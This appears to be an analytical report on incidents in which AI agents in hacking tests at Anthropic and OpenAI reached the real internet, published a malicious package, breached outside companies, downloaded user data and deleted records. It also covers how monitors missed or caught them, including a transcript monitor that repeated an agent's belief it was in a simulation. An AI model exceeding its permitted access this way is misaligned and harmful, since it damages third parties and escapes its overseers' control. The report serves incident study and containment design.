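At Anthropic, the agents did not have to break out. An outside partner had built hacking tests that told Claude it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake left the connection open. Each test asked Claude to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a fictional target. Anthropic counts seven runs in four incidents, with one agent in each run working for roughly 10 to 34 hours:

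- **Claude Mythos 5** published three versions of a malicious package on PyPI. Fifteen systems installed it, and the agent used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Over four runs, it downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- **An internal research model** broke into unrelated organizations' accounts, but stopped when it realized that they were real.
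- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into outside systems in January 2026, after it had tried to abandon the task and found that it couldn't.

No alarm about the real targets led anyone to intervene during these runs. Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 stored transcripts, and disclosed them on July 30. That search missed the January incident, which Anthropic found about seven months later, in August, while gathering transcripts for an investigation by METR.

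Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This makes it less likely that other large incidents went undetected, but Claude was both the subject of the search and the reviewer, and Anthropic's previous search had also relied on an AI agent.

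The internal research model was the only one that stopped its own attack. Anthropic thinks this may have been luck, because when it reran the model from several points in the transcript, the model continued the attack in most of the reruns. The January case suggests that giving agents a way to abandon tasks they can't or shouldn't complete would be an easy improvement, though it would help only with agents that would stop if they could.

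Anthropic notified the affected organizations, which could then change their passwords and look for damage. They could not take back user data that the agent had already downloaded.

### Would better monitoring have stopped them?

Both companies tested their monitoring systems on the incidents afterwards. OpenAI says the system it now uses, which examines models' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors catch the behavior reliably, and that the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three incidents it studied closely.

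These results are encouraging but probably too favorable, since the companies already knew what to look for. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads transcripts after the fact, still missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and its reasoning led the monitor to the same conclusion. A monitor that relies on an agent's explanation of its actions can repeat the agent's mistake.

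A simpler alarm, triggered by any successful connection to a public address, would not have had this weakness. These tests were supposed to have no internet access, so such a connection meant that something had gone wrong, whatever Claude believed. Anthropic used nearly the same signal in the first pass of its large search. A filter outside the sandbox that checked for this signal during the tests could have stopped each run at its first outside connection.

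In OpenAI's June incident, people received an alarm, investigated it and let the test continue, so better alarms would not have solved the problem. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false positive. Under that rule, the July 19 tests would have stopped at about 12:33, two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets, if responders had received the alarm immediately.

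The rule leads to more false positives but faster isolation. That is sensible for an internal test, because a mistaken pause wastes some computing time and delays researchers. The rule still depends on people following it when it is inconvenient. OpenAI is working on software that would end a test automatically if nobody answers the alert.

### Detection, decision and isolation times

The table compares the incidents. For OpenAI, it lists the June and July compromises of the package store separately.

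| Incident | Start | Detection | Isolation | Repaired | Beyond repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's package store | June 26 | June 27 | July 5 | Store rebuilt, credentials revoked | What models had learned in training |
| Hugging Face | July 11 | By July 13 | July 13 | Servers rebuilt, credentials replaced | Copies of private code and data |
| OpenAI's internal systems | July 19 | July 19, 12:03 | From 17:37 that day; last model July 29 | Accounts removed, rebuild of servers begun | Disclosure of 956 secrets |
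| Anthropic, Opus 4.6 | January | August | None; run over | Victims notified | Access already gained |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | A run of 10–34 hours | Search before July 30 | None; run over | Victims notified | Code already run on 15 systems |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | Four runs of 10–34 hours | Search before July 30 | None; runs over | Victim notified | Downloaded user data |
| Anthropic, internal model | A run of 10–34 hours | Search before July 30 | Model stopped itself | Victims notified | Access already gained |

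At Anthropic, almost all of the delay was in detection. The runs had ended by the time anyone looked, so nobody needed to isolate anything. A cap on total running time would have limited the harm without detection, but it would have had to be well below ten hours to make much difference in these cases.

OpenAI's main delay in June came between detection and isolation. The first alarm came within about a day, and taking the store offline took less than a day once responders understood the problem. Eight days passed in between because nobody had decided to stop the test. In July, by contrast, the agents had been reaching the internet for eleven days before the alarm that led OpenAI to act. Hugging Face was faster than OpenAI was in either month, taking about two and a half days for detection and isolation together.

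The June alarm, the investigation of the overloaded store, the start of the Hugging Face intrusion and the July 19 alarm all fell on a Saturday or Sunday. This doesn't prove that weekend staffing caused the delays, but agents work at the same speed every day, so a response that depends on office hours gives them more time to act on weekends.

All these reaction times would have been too long for a fast worm. Even Guan and colleagues' slow worm would have left defenders only about seven hours to isolate each machine. On July 19, the first action came five and a half hours after the alarm, which would have left little of that time for detection.

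### Why these were not worm outbreaks

Schneier asks how the Hugging Face attack differs from the Morris worm, a program that a graduate student released in 1988 and that spread across the early internet much faster than he had intended. His point is partly legal, since he also asks why nobody has charged OpenAI under the US computer crime law. The worm and the attack were both experiments that escaped, but they differ greatly for containment because the worm copied itself, whereas OpenAI had started every agent that joined the attack.

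The agents left a small program on some of Hugging Face's machines that checked for instructions every few seconds and carried them out. But the models that wrote the instructions stayed on OpenAI's servers. The group of agents could grow only by recruiting others that OpenAI had already launched, and it could not continue once OpenAI stopped them. The incidents therefore provide no estimate of a reproduction number, and they don't show whether any throttle or quarantine could have kept that number below 1.

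The incidents also provide little evidence about containing agents whose operator is hostile or unknown. OpenAI and Anthropic could read their agents' reasoning, search their transcripts and restrict access to their models. Hugging Face could do none of this and had to work from its own logs and credentials. A company attacked by a worm running on stolen hardware would be in the same position.

Much of the evidence comes from the companies whose agents caused the harm. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI chose the dates METR could study, and these ended on July 13. The account of how OpenAI detected and stopped its agents on July 19 therefore comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues also had too many transcripts to read and left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught several of its errors and expect they missed others. Anthropic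 has agreed to give METR at least eight weeks for its investigation, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the incident periods.
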